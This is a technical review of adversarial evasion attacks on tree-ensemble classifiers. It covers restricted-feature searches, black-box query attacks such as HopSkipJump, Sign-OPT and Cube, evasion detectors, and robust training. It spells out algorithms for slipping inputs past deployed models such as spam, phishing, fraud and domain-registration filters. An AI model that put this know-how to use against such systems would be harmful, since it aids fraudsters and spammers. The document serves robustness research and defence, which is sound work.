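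A larger budget also reduces the number of trees that can use the same feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test it at a budget of 0.015, five at 0.1, and three at 0.2. The largest L∞ budget in the MNIST tests was 0.03, whereas Chen and colleagues certified 78% of test digits at 0.2 on a robustly trained model. The accuracy of large-spread models at such budgets is unknown. The limit is stricter under L0, where a model with ten features can have at most ten trees that test anything.

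The image and web spam datasets have at least 254 features, which makes it easier to keep thresholds in different trees apart. But boosted models trained on two Twitter spam datasets with 15 and 25 features lost at most two points of accuracy. For one property of the model with 25 features, thresholds in different trees had to be more than three standard deviations apart, and accuracy did not fall measurably.

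On every test input, the Twitter models satisfied all three security properties tested, and checking 63,401 links took at most 12 seconds per property. However, the properties are weak. For example, one allows a change in a single feature, such as the number of tweets, to move the score by up to 8. The score could therefore go from −4 to +4, which raises the predicted probability of the positive class from about 2% to 98%. The theory and all the tests cover only two-class models.

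## Attacking the same model many times

Unless a model is large-spread, a defender usually has to run a slow search for every input, and measuring robustness or hardening a model can take thousands of such searches. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues) studies tree ensembles that choose a system's actions, and checking their safety also means querying one model repeatedly. Some attackers also need many searches. For example, some domain registries use models to flag suspicious registrations, and a scammer may need to get many domains past the same model.

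The usual attacks start from scratch on each input. Cascioli and colleagues found that this repeats a lot of work, because evasions of the same model tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 evasions each for an MNIST model and a web spam model. For both, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions. They attribute this to unusually sensitive parts of an ensemble, where crossing a few thresholds changes the score a lot.

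### Finding the shared features

The method learns which features matter while it attacks the first few hundred inputs:

1. Attack 100 inputs with the full search and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the 5% of features that change most often.
3. Attack 100 new inputs, allowing only the selected features to change. Whenever this restricted search fails, run the full search on the same input. If the full search finds an evasion, count a miss.
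4. If a statistical test shows that the miss rate is below 25%, keep the selection. Otherwise, update the counts, enlarge the selection to 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the features, and repeat step 3 each time.
5. If all four selections fail the test, use the top 40% without another test. Beyond that, the full search is more efficient.

The test computes an upper confidence limit for the miss rate from the number of misses in the sample, and the selection passes if this limit is below 25%. Because four tests give four chances of passing by luck, each is allowed an error probability of only 2.5%, which keeps the overall confidence at 90%. A selection can then miss roughly 16 of the 100 inputs and still pass. The learning phase uses at most 500 inputs, and the evasions found during it are as valid as any others.

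### Simplifying the trees

Once the selection is final, the method freezes all the other features at the current input's values. Any test on a frozen feature has a known result, so the method removes the test and the branch that the input cannot reach. Suppose a tree tests whether someone's height is below 200 and, if so, whether their age is below 50. If age is frozen at 55, the method removes the age test and the branch for younger people. The MILP then has fewer variables, and Veritas has fewer leaves to combine.

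An evasion of the simplified model also works on the original. It does not change the frozen features, so it never reaches a branch that the method removed, and both models give it the same score.

A failed search is less informative. In the three-tree example from the first section, the victim is (4, 2). If x2 is frozen, Tree 2 always gives −1. Within an L∞ radius of 2, the attacker can raise x1 past 5 but not past 7, so the score reaches at most −0.5. This proves that changing x1 alone cannot produce an evasion within the radius. The victim is still not robust, because changing both features produces an evasion near (5, 3). If the restricted search runs out of time, it does not rule out even the evasions that use only the selected features.

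If the restricted attempt fails in either way, the fallback variant runs the full search on the original model, so it finds an evasion whenever the full search alone would have. The restricted attempt is limited to one second for the MILP and a tenth of a second for Veritas, compared with a minute for the full search.

However, the fallback variant can miss the smallest change. With a radius of 4 in the same example, the restricted search succeeds by moving x1 just past 7, a change of 3, so the fallback never runs and the variant misses the evasion at a distance of 1. The variant can measure how many inputs are vulnerable within a radius as accurately as the full search, but it overestimates the average r*. For the boosted MNIST model, the exact average was 0.006 and the fallback variant gave 0.020.

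### How much time it saves

Cascioli and colleagues tested the method on ten two-class datasets, which had 33 to 784 features and covered subjects including images, web spam, particle physics and road accidents. On each dataset they trained boosted trees, a random forest and a GROOT forest, which is a random forest trained to resist small changes. Most models had 50 trees, but the forests attacked with the MILP had 25 because larger ones took too long. Each run attacked 10,000 inputs under L∞. The table gives averages over the ten datasets, calculated from the paper's detailed results. A miss is an input for which the restricted search wrongly reports that no evasion exists.

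| Model and solver | Speed-up, restricted search | Speed-up, with fallback | Misses, restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, MILP | 5× | 3× | 8% |
| Boosted trees, Veritas | 4× | 2× | 8% |
| Random forest, MILP | 7× | 4× | 6% |
| Random forest, Veritas | 11× | 3× | 8% |
| GROOT forest, MILP | 7× | 4× | 7% |
| GROOT forest, Veritas | 16× | 6× | 7% |

The restricted search was 1.4 to 36 times faster than the full search, and the fallback variant was 1.1 to 20.5 times faster. On average, the selection contained 17% of the features. The miss rate never exceeded 17.1%, below the 25% limit, but timeouts don't count as misses. In the worst case, Veritas on a random forest for vehicle data, the restricted search found evasions for only 67% of the vulnerable inputs, partly because 16% of its searches timed out.

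The fallback variant needed the full search for 10.5% of inputs on average, and these inputs could be much harder than the rest. On the web spam forest, Veritas needed the full search for 14% of the inputs, and those searches took more than half as long as running the full search on all 10,000 inputs. This is why the fallback variant was only 1.2 times faster there, although the restricted search alone was 3.9 times faster.

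For someone who only needs evasions within a given radius, the choice of solver can affect running time more than the restriction does. On the boosted MNIST model, the restriction cut the MILP's time from 24 minutes to 3.4 minutes, but Veritas took 48 seconds without the restriction and 19 seconds with it. Veritas looks here for the evasion that the model misclassifies most confidently, while the MILP looks for the smallest change.

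The method helps more on larger models. When Cascioli and colleagues added trees or made them deeper on MNIST, the full search's run time grew much faster than the restricted search's. The method brought no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features, and they did not test it under the L1 or L2 norm.

### When a shared set is not enough

The raw counts are weak evidence that evasions depend on a few features. Under L∞, many evasions can tie for the smallest change, and the counts reflect whichever one the solver returns. The success of the restricted search is better evidence, because it shows that changing only the selected features is enough to flip the prediction for most inputs.

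The selected pixels may be enough only because the radius is so large. For the boosted MNIST model the radius was 0.3, about 50 times the average r*, so most inputs have many evasions within that radius, and one of them is likely to use the selected pixels. The restricted search needed an average change of 0.021 on this model, so at a radius of 0.01 it would probably miss many inputs that the full search could flip. The GROOT forest for the same data is a harder test, because the radius is 0.4 and the average r* is 0.277. The restricted search still flipped 87% of the vulnerable inputs on this forest, using about 5% of the pixels.

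The useful features can also differ between groups of inputs. A threshold matters only if an input reaches that split with a value close enough to cross it, so inputs that take different branches can have different weak points. Suppose 5% of loan applicants are businesses, and flipping their applications requires changing features that only businesses have. These features would rank low in the overall counts, so the restricted search could miss every business and still pass the test with an overall miss rate of about 5%. The test also assumes that later inputs resemble the first few hundred. A defender can check for both problems by comparing miss rates across groups and repeating the test periodically.

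A small set of features may also fail on a large-spread ensemble, because an attacker must change at least ten features to flip ten trees.

### What a small shared set means for a defender

A defender can use a short list of features that flip the prediction for most inputs to decide what to protect first, for instance by checking those values against a second source. Naik and colleagues' counting tool could then estimate how many regions of the input space are sensitive to these features. But protecting them may not stop the attacks, because the experiments show only that the listed features are sufficient for an evasion, and other evasions may avoid them. To find out, a defender can freeze the listed features and search over the rest.

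Cascioli and colleagues recommend the restricted search for hardening because it produces many evasions quickly and missing a few does little harm. But all these evasions change the same features, so a model trained on them may stay vulnerable to changes in other features. Adding some evasions from the full search would reduce this risk.

Retraining may also move the weak points. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) compares many single trees that fit the same data almost equally well. Inputs altered to fool the best tree worked less well on trees whose predictions differed more from that tree's. The correlation between this difference and robustness was above 0.7 on four of six datasets. Some weak points therefore come from the particular model rather than the data, so a defender who retrains should look for the model's shared features again.

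### Detecting attacks on a deployed model

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to detect altered inputs as they arrive. Large sets of evasions are useful for testing such a detector, but it does not have to learn from them. The detector in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) uses only ordinary training data.

Their method relies on the fact that most valid leaf tuples never occur in the training data. An ensemble of eight trees on California housing data has 385,214 valid tuples, while the dataset has about 20,600 examples. An evasion replaces some of the victim's leaves with leaves that favour the other class, often producing a combination that no real example has produced.

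The detector compares the new input's leaf tuple with those of correctly classified training examples that have the same predicted class. The input's "OC-score" is the number of trees in which its leaf differs from that of the closest such example. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can decline to predict.

Suppose the positive training examples for the three-tree model are (8, 2) and (9, 5). The evasion at (5.1, 3.1) reaches the right leaf in Trees 1 and 2 and the left leaf in Tree 3. It differs from (9, 5) in one tree and from (8, 2) in two, so its score is 1. A genuine positive input at (8.5, 6) reaches the same leaves as (9, 5) and scores 0. But the evasion at (7.1, 2) reaches the same leaves as (8, 2), so it also scores 0 and escapes detection.

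Devos and colleagues tested the detector on eight datasets, with 2,000 normal inputs and 500 evasions from each of four attacks: LT-Attack, Veritas, Cube and an exact search. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen evasion scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while the detector's was 0.90 to 1.00 on boosted trees, 0.91 to 1.00 on random forests and 0.85 to 0.99 on GROOT forests.

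A simpler detector flags inputs that the model classifies with low confidence. On boosted trees, it did slightly better than the OC-score against the two attacks that look for the smallest change (an AUC of 0.98 versus 0.94), since these stop just past the boundary between the classes, where confidence is low. Against Veritas and Cube, which produce high-confidence mistakes, its AUC was only 0.63, compared with 0.97 for the OC-score. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), an earlier version of the work, includes speech data on which the model's confidence was higher for strongly altered inputs than for normal ones.

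Computing the score took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight datasets. On the largest dataset, keeping only 10% of the training examples cut the time by 97% and barely affected detection.

In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared the OC-score with their own detector, which uses precomputed regions where evasions are possible. They report AUCs of 0.50, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.38 for the OC-score on four intrusion datasets. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the two low values still suggest that defenders should test the OC-score on their own data before relying on it.

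A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms, because real attacks are usually much rarer than in these tests, where half the inputs were evasions. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of normal inputs. Only about one in 50 flagged inputs would be an attack.

Devos and colleagues prove that evasions have higher OC-scores on average than normal inputs, but the proof assumes that evasions land in unusual leaf tuples. An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid such tuples. RBA-Appr and LIRE already come close to doing this because they search only regions that contain data points. If such an attack moves the victim into the cell of a correctly classified training example of the other class, the two share every leaf. The OC-score is then zero if the detector uses that example. These attacks usually need larger changes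 than the minimum, so the detector still makes evasion harder but cannot rule it out.

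## Attacks that see only the model's outputs

LT-Attack needs the thresholds and leaf values of every tree, which a fraudster or spammer rarely has. Black-box attacks need only the model's score or predicted class. Defenders also use these attacks, because the same program works on any kind of classifier. But on tree ensembles, black-box attacks often change the input much more than necessary, and they sometimes fail to find an evasion even when many exist.

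### Why small test steps fail

ZOO estimates a gradient from the model's scores, one feature at a time. It adds a small step h to feature j and computes

(f(x + h·ej) − f(x)) / h

where ej changes only that feature. (In practice, f here is a loss calculated from the score.) It then moves each feature in the direction that the estimate favours.

In the three-tree example, the class flips if x1 exceeds 7, or if x1 exceeds 5 and x2 exceeds 3. From the victim (4, 2), a step of 0.01 on either feature leaves the score unchanged, so both estimates are zero and the attack has no direction to follow. If x1 started at 4.995, the same step would cross the threshold at 5 and raise the score by 2, for an estimate of 200. A step of 0.001 would fall short of the threshold and give an estimate of zero. If x1 ranges from 0 to 10, a step of 0.01 from a random position crosses one of its two thresholds only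 0.2% of the time.

The July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarev, whose phishing results appear in the first section, covers four security datasets. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over perturbation sizes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. HopSkipJump is a hard-label attack.

| Dataset (features) | Model | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
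|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses (48) | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| | Boosted | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15, intrusions (43) | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | Boosted | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, connected devices (10) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| | Boosted | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic (83) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
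| | Boosted | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

ZOO had almost no effect on the boosted models on three datasets and a small effect on UNSW-NB15. In their discussion, Rajhans and Khawarev put the ZOO figure at 0.97 to 0.99 on all four datasets, but one of their own results is 0.886. When they repeated the comparison with five random seeds, the average gap between ZOO and Square Attack on boosted models was 0.53 to 0.58, depending on the dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

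They also varied the share of features ZOO could probe. Raising it from 12% to 100% made no difference to the boosted model on the phishing data but lowered the average accuracy on UNSW-NB15 from 0.964 to 0.852, so some of the test steps there must have crossed thresholds.

Rajhans and Khawarev's forests had deeper trees, up to 12 levels instead of 6 on the first two datasets. Deeper trees can have many more thresholds, and a small step then crosses one more often. This is a likelier reason for ZOO's better results against forests than Rajhans and Khawarev's explanation, smoother boundaries, because a forest is a step function too.

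ZOO's altered inputs sometimes left their original cells. Rajhans and Khawarev computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features, and found that these changed considerably even when the predicted class did not. For trees, SHAP values depend only on the results of threshold tests, so the altered inputs must have crossed some thresholds. They mostly did not move in directions that flip the class.

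### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Hard-label attacks receive even less information than ZOO, yet they can work better on trees. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced an attack, OPT, that searches for a direction instead of a point. For a direction θ, it asks how far the victim must move before the class changes:

g(θ) = min λ > 0 such that class(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ class(x)

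The smallest value of g over all directions is r* under L2. The predicted class jumps at the boundary, but the distance to the boundary usually changes gradually as the direction turns. For the victim (4, 2), with angles measured from the x1 axis towards the x2 axis:

| Angle | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 |
| 10° | 3.05 |
| 18.4° | 3.16 |
| 30° | 2.00 |
| 45° | 1.41 |
| 60° | 2.00 |

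Turning from 30° to 31° shortens the distance from 2.00 to 1.94, so a small test step now gives useful information. (On trees g can still jump, for instance where a ray just misses the corner of a nearby region of the other class.)

OPT computes g from labels alone. For the first direction, it tries points at equal intervals along the ray until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the last two points. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold. For later directions, it starts from the previous distance, increases or decreases it by 1% at a time until the label changes, then runs another binary search.

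To improve the direction, OPT picks a random vector u and computes

ĝ = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

with β = 0.005, averages this over 20 random vectors, and updates θ to θ − ηĝ, where η is a step size that it chooses by trial. The formula closely resembles ZOO's, but it measures a change in distance where ZOO measures a change in score.

Cheng and colleagues tested OPT on two boosted models. On HIGGS, the average L2 change was 0.346 after about 4,200 queries, 0.218 after 11,100 and 0.170 after 29,600. On MNIST, it fell only from 0.611 after 5,100 queries to 0.551 after 32,200.

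### Using fewer queries

OPT uses most of its queries to measure distances precisely. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces these measurements with a single yes-or-no test. Suppose the current direction is 30° and the boundary lies at a distance of 2. To check whether 31° is better, the attack queries the point at distance 2 in that direction, about (5.71, 3.03). The model classifies it as positive, so the boundary is closer in that direction. At 29° the point is about (5.75, 2.97), which is still negative, so the boundary is farther. Sign-OPT combines many such answers into one update. The paper reports 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

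HopSkipJump samples random points around a point on the decision boundary. It compares those with the wrong class to those with the original class to estimate the direction that leads away from the victim's class. It takes a step in that direction, then uses binary search along the line back to the victim to find a new boundary point. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Sign-OPT used 200 queries per iteration and HopSkipJump used 100 to 632.

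*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes RayS, a 2020 attack by Chen and Gu that searches over a discrete set of directions instead of estimating gradients. In each direction, every feature moves up or down by the same amount. RayS reverses the change to a group of features and queries one point in the new direction, at the best distance found so far. It uses further queries for a binary search only if the model still misclassifies that point.

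Suppose RayS starts by raising x1 and lowering x2 in the three-tree example, which flips the class at an L∞ distance of 3. Reversing the direction of x2 and testing just beyond the same distance gives a point near (7, 5), which is positive, and binary search then finds the true minimum of 1. RayS suits L∞ because moving every feature by the same amount gives the same distance as moving only one. But it can miss an evasion that requires some feature to stay unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did not include RayS in their comparison, so how close it comes to the exact minimum on those models is unknown.

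### Why the searches get stuck

The table of angles also shows how OPT can fail. From a starting direction of 10°, turning towards 0° shortens the distance from 3.05 to 3.00, while turning towards 45° first lengthens it. A search that follows the slope of g therefore ends at 0° with a distance of 3, more than twice the minimum. Sign-OPT uses the same slope, so it also ends there.

HopSkipJump has the same problem. At the boundary point (7, 2.5), the points with the wrong class lie to the right, so it might step to (8, 2.5). The line from there back to the victim crosses the boundary at about (7, 2.38). Repeating this brings the point down to (7, 2), directly opposite the victim, where any further step to the right leads back to the same point.

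The boundary of a tree ensemble consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one axis, and many of its corners and faces can trap a search in this way. Cheng and colleagues prove that OPT converges, but their proof requires a smooth g and guarantees only a point where the slope is nearly zero, which can itself be a trap.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, ran Sign-OPT from about 400 random starts on one MNIST image to measure how much the starting point matters. The final L2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 on a neural network and from 0.5 to 1.5 on a boosted model, so an unlucky run on the boosted model could end at three times the distance of a lucky one.

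Their remedy is to keep a pool of directions, improve each for a while, discard the worst, and replace them with new ones that resemble the best so far. Applied to OPT, this reduced the average L2 change from 0.169 to 0.103 on the boosted HIGGS model and from 0.952 to 0.722 on the boosted MNIST model. However, Cheng and colleagues had reached 0.551 with plain OPT on what Xiao and colleagues describe as the same MNIST model, so the MNIST improvement may come partly from a weak baseline.

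Pooling also takes many queries. On a neural network for MNIST, a pool of 30 directions needed about 252,000 queries per image, compared with 25,000 for a single run of Sign-OPT. Running Sign-OPT separately from 30 starting points took 771,000 queries and gave a worse result than pooling.

### Random jumps

With access to the score, an attacker can avoid both small steps and the boundary. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, designed the Cube attack for boosted trees. It works within a fixed L∞ radius ε:

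1. For each feature, choose −2ε, 0 or +2ε at random. By default, half of the features change.
2. Add these changes to the current input and clip each feature to within ε of the victim's value.
3. Keep the new input if its score is closer to the wrong class. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

A change of 2ε is enough to move a feature from any allowed value to an end of its range, so a feature that has moved is always at one end. With ε = 1.1 in the three-tree example, a jump may take x1 to 5.1, which raises the score from −2.5 to −0.5. The attack keeps this change, and a later jump takes x2 to 3.1, which raises the score to +1.5 and flips the class.

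Cube never tries values between the victim's value and the ends of the allowed range. If the class flips only when x1 is between 5 and 5.5, an attack from x1 = 4 with ε = 2 tries 2, 4 and 6 and misses it. Andriushchenko and Hein consider this unlikely because the radii of interest are small. For many of their models, the share of inputs that Cube attacked successfully was exactly the share that their verifier could not certify, so Cube missed no inputs that could be evaded on those models.

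Square Attack works in a similar way and is named after the square patches it changes in images. Of the three attacks Rajhans and Khawarev used, it was the strongest on every model.

### How far from the minimum

Zhang and colleagues ran three of these attacks and the exact solver on the same ordinary boosted models. The table gives average L∞ distances, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Exact r* | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube |
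|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 0.065 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.143 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.014 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 |
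| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

On MNIST, Sign-OPT's evasions were 14 times larger than necessary, HopSkipJump's 8 times and Cube's 4 times. The gaps were smaller on most datasets with few features. Cube's advantage may come partly from its 20 starting points, since the two hard-label attacks had one each. OPT shows a similar pattern. On the MNIST model, Chen and colleagues found an average of 0.070 for OPT and put r* at 0.011. OPT's result was about 35 times the minimum on web spam, but within about 5% of it on breast cancer.

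Cube did worst on breast cancer, possibly because it assumes small radii and even the smallest evasion there moves a feature by about a fifth of its range. On a robustly trained model for the same data, Cube's average distance was 0.888, while the exact minimum averaged 0.401. On the random forests that Zhang and colleagues tested, Cube's average L∞ distance was within 13% of the minimum on only three of nine datasets, and on breast cancer it was again more than twice the minimum.

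These errors make robust training look much less effective than it is, even more so than LT-Attack's errors do. On MNIST, robust training increased the exact distance about nineteenfold, but the increase was only about fivefold when measured with Cube, threefold with HopSkipJump and less than threefold with Sign-OPT.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can also label a training set by querying the model, train a substitute model on it, and attack the substitute with a white-box method. The attack works if it transfers, meaning that the real model also misclassifies the resulting input.

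Transfer to a tree ensemble depends on where the substitute's thresholds lie. Suppose the substitute places its thresholds at 5.2 and 3.2 instead of 5 and 3. Its smallest evasion, near (5.2, 3.2), also fools the three-tree model. If the thresholds are at 4.8 and 2.8, the smallest evasion is near (4.8, 2.8), where the three-tree model's score is still −2.5, so the attack fails. Moving further past the substitute's thresholds makes success more likely, but the change is then larger than necessary. Cheng and colleagues, citing work on neural networks, note that attacks through substitutes usually produce much larger changes and succeed less often than attacks that query the model directly.

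Evasions made on other kinds of model can also fool trees. In 2016 work on transferability, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. Images altered to fool a neural network usually fooled a decision tree too, but images altered to fool the tree rarely fooled the network. An attack on a tree can stop as soon as a few pixels cross the tree's thresholds, and such a small change may have little effect on a network's score. But they tested a single tree, and an ensemble is harder to fool by accident because changing one vote is seldom enough.

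Substitute models can themselves be trees. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 attack on ensembles whose inputs and outputs are all binary. The attack assigns each feature a weight and uses the weights to choose which features to change. If the real model is hidden, the attack works from a substitute.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A failed attack gives no bound on r*, because the search may have missed an adversarial example that exists. On the UNSW-NB15 forest, for example, average accuracy was 0.844 under HopSkipJump and 0.184 under Square Attack. Someone who ran only HopSkipJump would have concluded that the forest was fairly robust.

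Small query budgets make such mistakes more likely. Rajhans and Khawarev limited HopSkipJump to 8 iterations with 20 samples each and ran it on 120 inputs instead of 300. It fell furthest behind Square Attack on datasets with many features and nearly matched it on the ten-feature dataset. With more queries, HopSkipJump would probably have lowered accuracy further on the larger datasets.

Some defences interfere with the search without removing the evasions. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues train a set of classifiers on different groups of features and use a random selection of them to answer each query. This disrupts binary search, which relies on the same input always getting the same label. In their test, the success rate of a hard-label attack fell from 100% on an ordinary classifier to 32% on the defended one. The ordinary classifier was a support vector machine and the data were 600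 synthetic examples, so the result is weak evidence about trees. The attack was also designed for fixed answers, and an attacker who repeated each query and took the most common label might do better.

Testing a hardened model with the attack used to harden it can also give false confidence. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their models on inputs altered by Square Attack. The boosted phishing model's average accuracy under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, but that gain does not show how the model would perform against a search that uses its thresholds. The same retraining lowered the phishing forest's accuracy under all three attacks.

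Defenders who own the model can instead use LT-Attack, which found smaller L∞ changes than all three black-box attacks on every ordinary boosted model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. If LT-Attack also finds no evasion within the chosen radius, only a verifier can show whether one exists.

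## Are boosted trees as brittle as neural networks?

On the image task where researchers compared them most directly, ordinary boosted trees were easier to fool than a small neural network. On tabular data, neither type is consistently harder to fool. Training can also make a large difference. On one dataset, after a boosted model was trained to resist small changes to its inputs, the smallest change that fooled it was more than 20 times larger.

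### The 2016 ranking

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on 11,876 MNIST images to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and tested them on another 1,990. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. They tuned the models on the test images because they wanted the most accurate version of each kind, not an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

| Model | Details | Test error | Evasion distances |
|---|---|---|---|
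| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, up to 22 levels | 0.20% | exact |
| Linear, L1 penalty | logistic regression | 1.5% | exact |
| Linear, L2 penalty | logistic regression | 1.5% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 30 linear classifiers per class | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 tanh units | 0.25% | best effort |
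| RBF support vector machine | Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | best effort |

The L1 penalty pushes most of a linear model's weights to zero, while the L2 penalty keeps all of them small. The convex polytope machine is a shallow neural network that computes 30 linear scores for each class and picks the class with the highest single score. The support vector machine compares the input with stored training examples and gives nearby ones more influence.

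The team then chose 100 test images that all the models classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each image, under L0, L1, L2 and L∞, that would make each model misclassify it. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four distances. Even the linear models were harder to evade, although they made at least six times as many test errors. The support vector machine appeared the hardest to evade, and the neural network and the convex polytope machine were about equally hard to evade.

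Kantchelian and colleagues describe the L1 and L2 changes that fooled the trees as negligible. Zhang and colleagues later found an exact average L2 distance of 0.183 for another boosted model on the same two digits, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by less than a fifth of its range.

One hypothesis, from 2014, is that neural networks are easy to fool because they are nearly linear around each input, so many tiny changes add up. Tree ensembles are very far from linear and ranked as even easier to evade than neural networks, so near-linearity can't be the only cause of brittleness.

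### How secure the ranking is

The distances for the neural network and the support vector machine are only upper bounds. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked them with projected gradient descent under L1, L2 and L∞, and with a search that changes one pixel at a time under L0. A better attack might have found smaller changes, perhaps smaller than those that fool the trees. For the trees, the solver proved that no smaller change exists, so the comparison favours the network and the support vector machine.

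As with the trees, the solver could find the convex polytope machine's smallest evasions exactly. This model was clearly harder to evade than the trees, so loose bounds cannot explain the whole gap. Its results also closely matched the tanh network's, which suggests that the network's bounds were not wildly wrong. The support vector machine's ranking as the hardest to evade is less certain, because no similar model was solved exactly for comparison.

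The results may also not carry over to larger networks or harder tasks. The network had only 150 hidden units and no convolutional layers, which most image networks of the time used. The task had only two classes, and adding classes can greatly reduce the change needed to cause an error. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the exact L∞ distance for boosted trees averaged 0.065 on 2s and 6s but 0.014 on all ten digits. A network's distances might shrink too, so the effect of more classes on the ranking is unknown.

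The Sign-OPT results from Xiao and colleagues agree with the 2016 ranking, though they cover only one MNIST image. The smallest L2 change found was 1.36 for the neural network and 0.5 for the boosted model. The true gap could be wider, because Sign-OPT overestimates the minimum change especially on trees. On the boosted model for all ten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that Sign-OPT's average L2 change was 1.20, compared with an exact minimum of 0.043.

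### Why ordinary trees break so easily

Ordinary tree training chooses the split that best separates the classes and ignores how close the training points lie to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen et al., 2019) illustrates this with ten points. A split on one feature separates them perfectly, but every point lies so close to the threshold that a small change moves it across, so the worst-case accuracy is zero. A split on the other feature is less accurate on the original points, but it still classifies seven of the ten correctly under any attack of the same size.

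Many thresholds also lie close to values that are very common in the data. In MNIST, for example, most background pixels are exactly 0. A threshold at 0.01 can separate blank pixels from faintly grey ones, and an attacker can cross it with a change too small to see. The histograms in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* show that ordinary boosted models have thresholds arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. On breast-cancer data, a model trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 had no thresholds above 0.7.

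Different trees often test the same feature at nearly the same value. The 2016 boosted model had up to 15,000 tests on 784 pixels, or about 19 per pixel on average. If ten trees split on one pixel between 0.50 and 0.52, an attacker who moves that pixel by just over 0.02 can change the output of all ten. The number of thresholds is only part of the explanation, since adding trees to a forest does little to its robustness. Depth seems to matter more, as forests with deeper trees were usually easier to evade on the larger datasets in tests by Gerlach and colleagues.

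Some ensembles also depend heavily on a few features. When Chen and colleagues tested MNIST pixels one at a time, a few pixels in the ordinary model had very small safe ranges compared with those in a robustly trained one. The linear models in the 2016 experiment had a similar weakness. The L1-penalized model was considerably more brittle than the L2-penalized one, which Kantchelian and colleagues attribute to large weights on a few pixels.

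### How much training changes the result

If the choice of splits causes much of the brittleness, choosing them differently should help. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* scores each candidate split by the worst outcome an attacker could cause, given that the attacker could move any training point within ε of the threshold to either side. It then picks the split with the best worst-case score, which it approximates to save time.

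The table shows exact average distances for boosted models with and without this training. Chen and colleagues measured the L∞ distances, and Zhang and colleagues the L2 distances.

| Dataset | L∞: ordinary | L∞: robust | L2: ordinary | L2: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.011 | 0.264 | 0.043 | 0.670 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 0.057 | 0.313 | 0.183 | 0.762 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.014 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.233 |
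| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.400 | 0.280 | 0.431 |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.132 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.025 |

An attacker has to change pixels by about 3 grey levels out of 256 to fool the ordinary ten-digit model, and by about 67 to fool the robustly trained one. Zhang and colleagues measured the same two models on different samples of images and found nearly the same L∞ distances.

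The gain is much smaller on some other datasets, and it is doubtful on ijcnn1. Zhang and colleagues found that with robust training, the average L∞ distance on ijcnn1 fell from 0.031 to 0.022, whereas Chen and colleagues found a small rise. Both teams used the same models, so the difference probably comes from the examples they sampled.

Gerlach and colleagues found an even larger effect when detecting fraud in a dataset of card payments. They allowed changes of only 0.00015 and used an exact solver to calculate each model's accuracy under the worst such change. The accuracy of an ordinary random forest fell from 77% to 10%, and that of ordinary boosted trees from 76% to 3%. GROOT forests fell only from 77% to 76%, and one type of robustly boosted model stayed at 78%.

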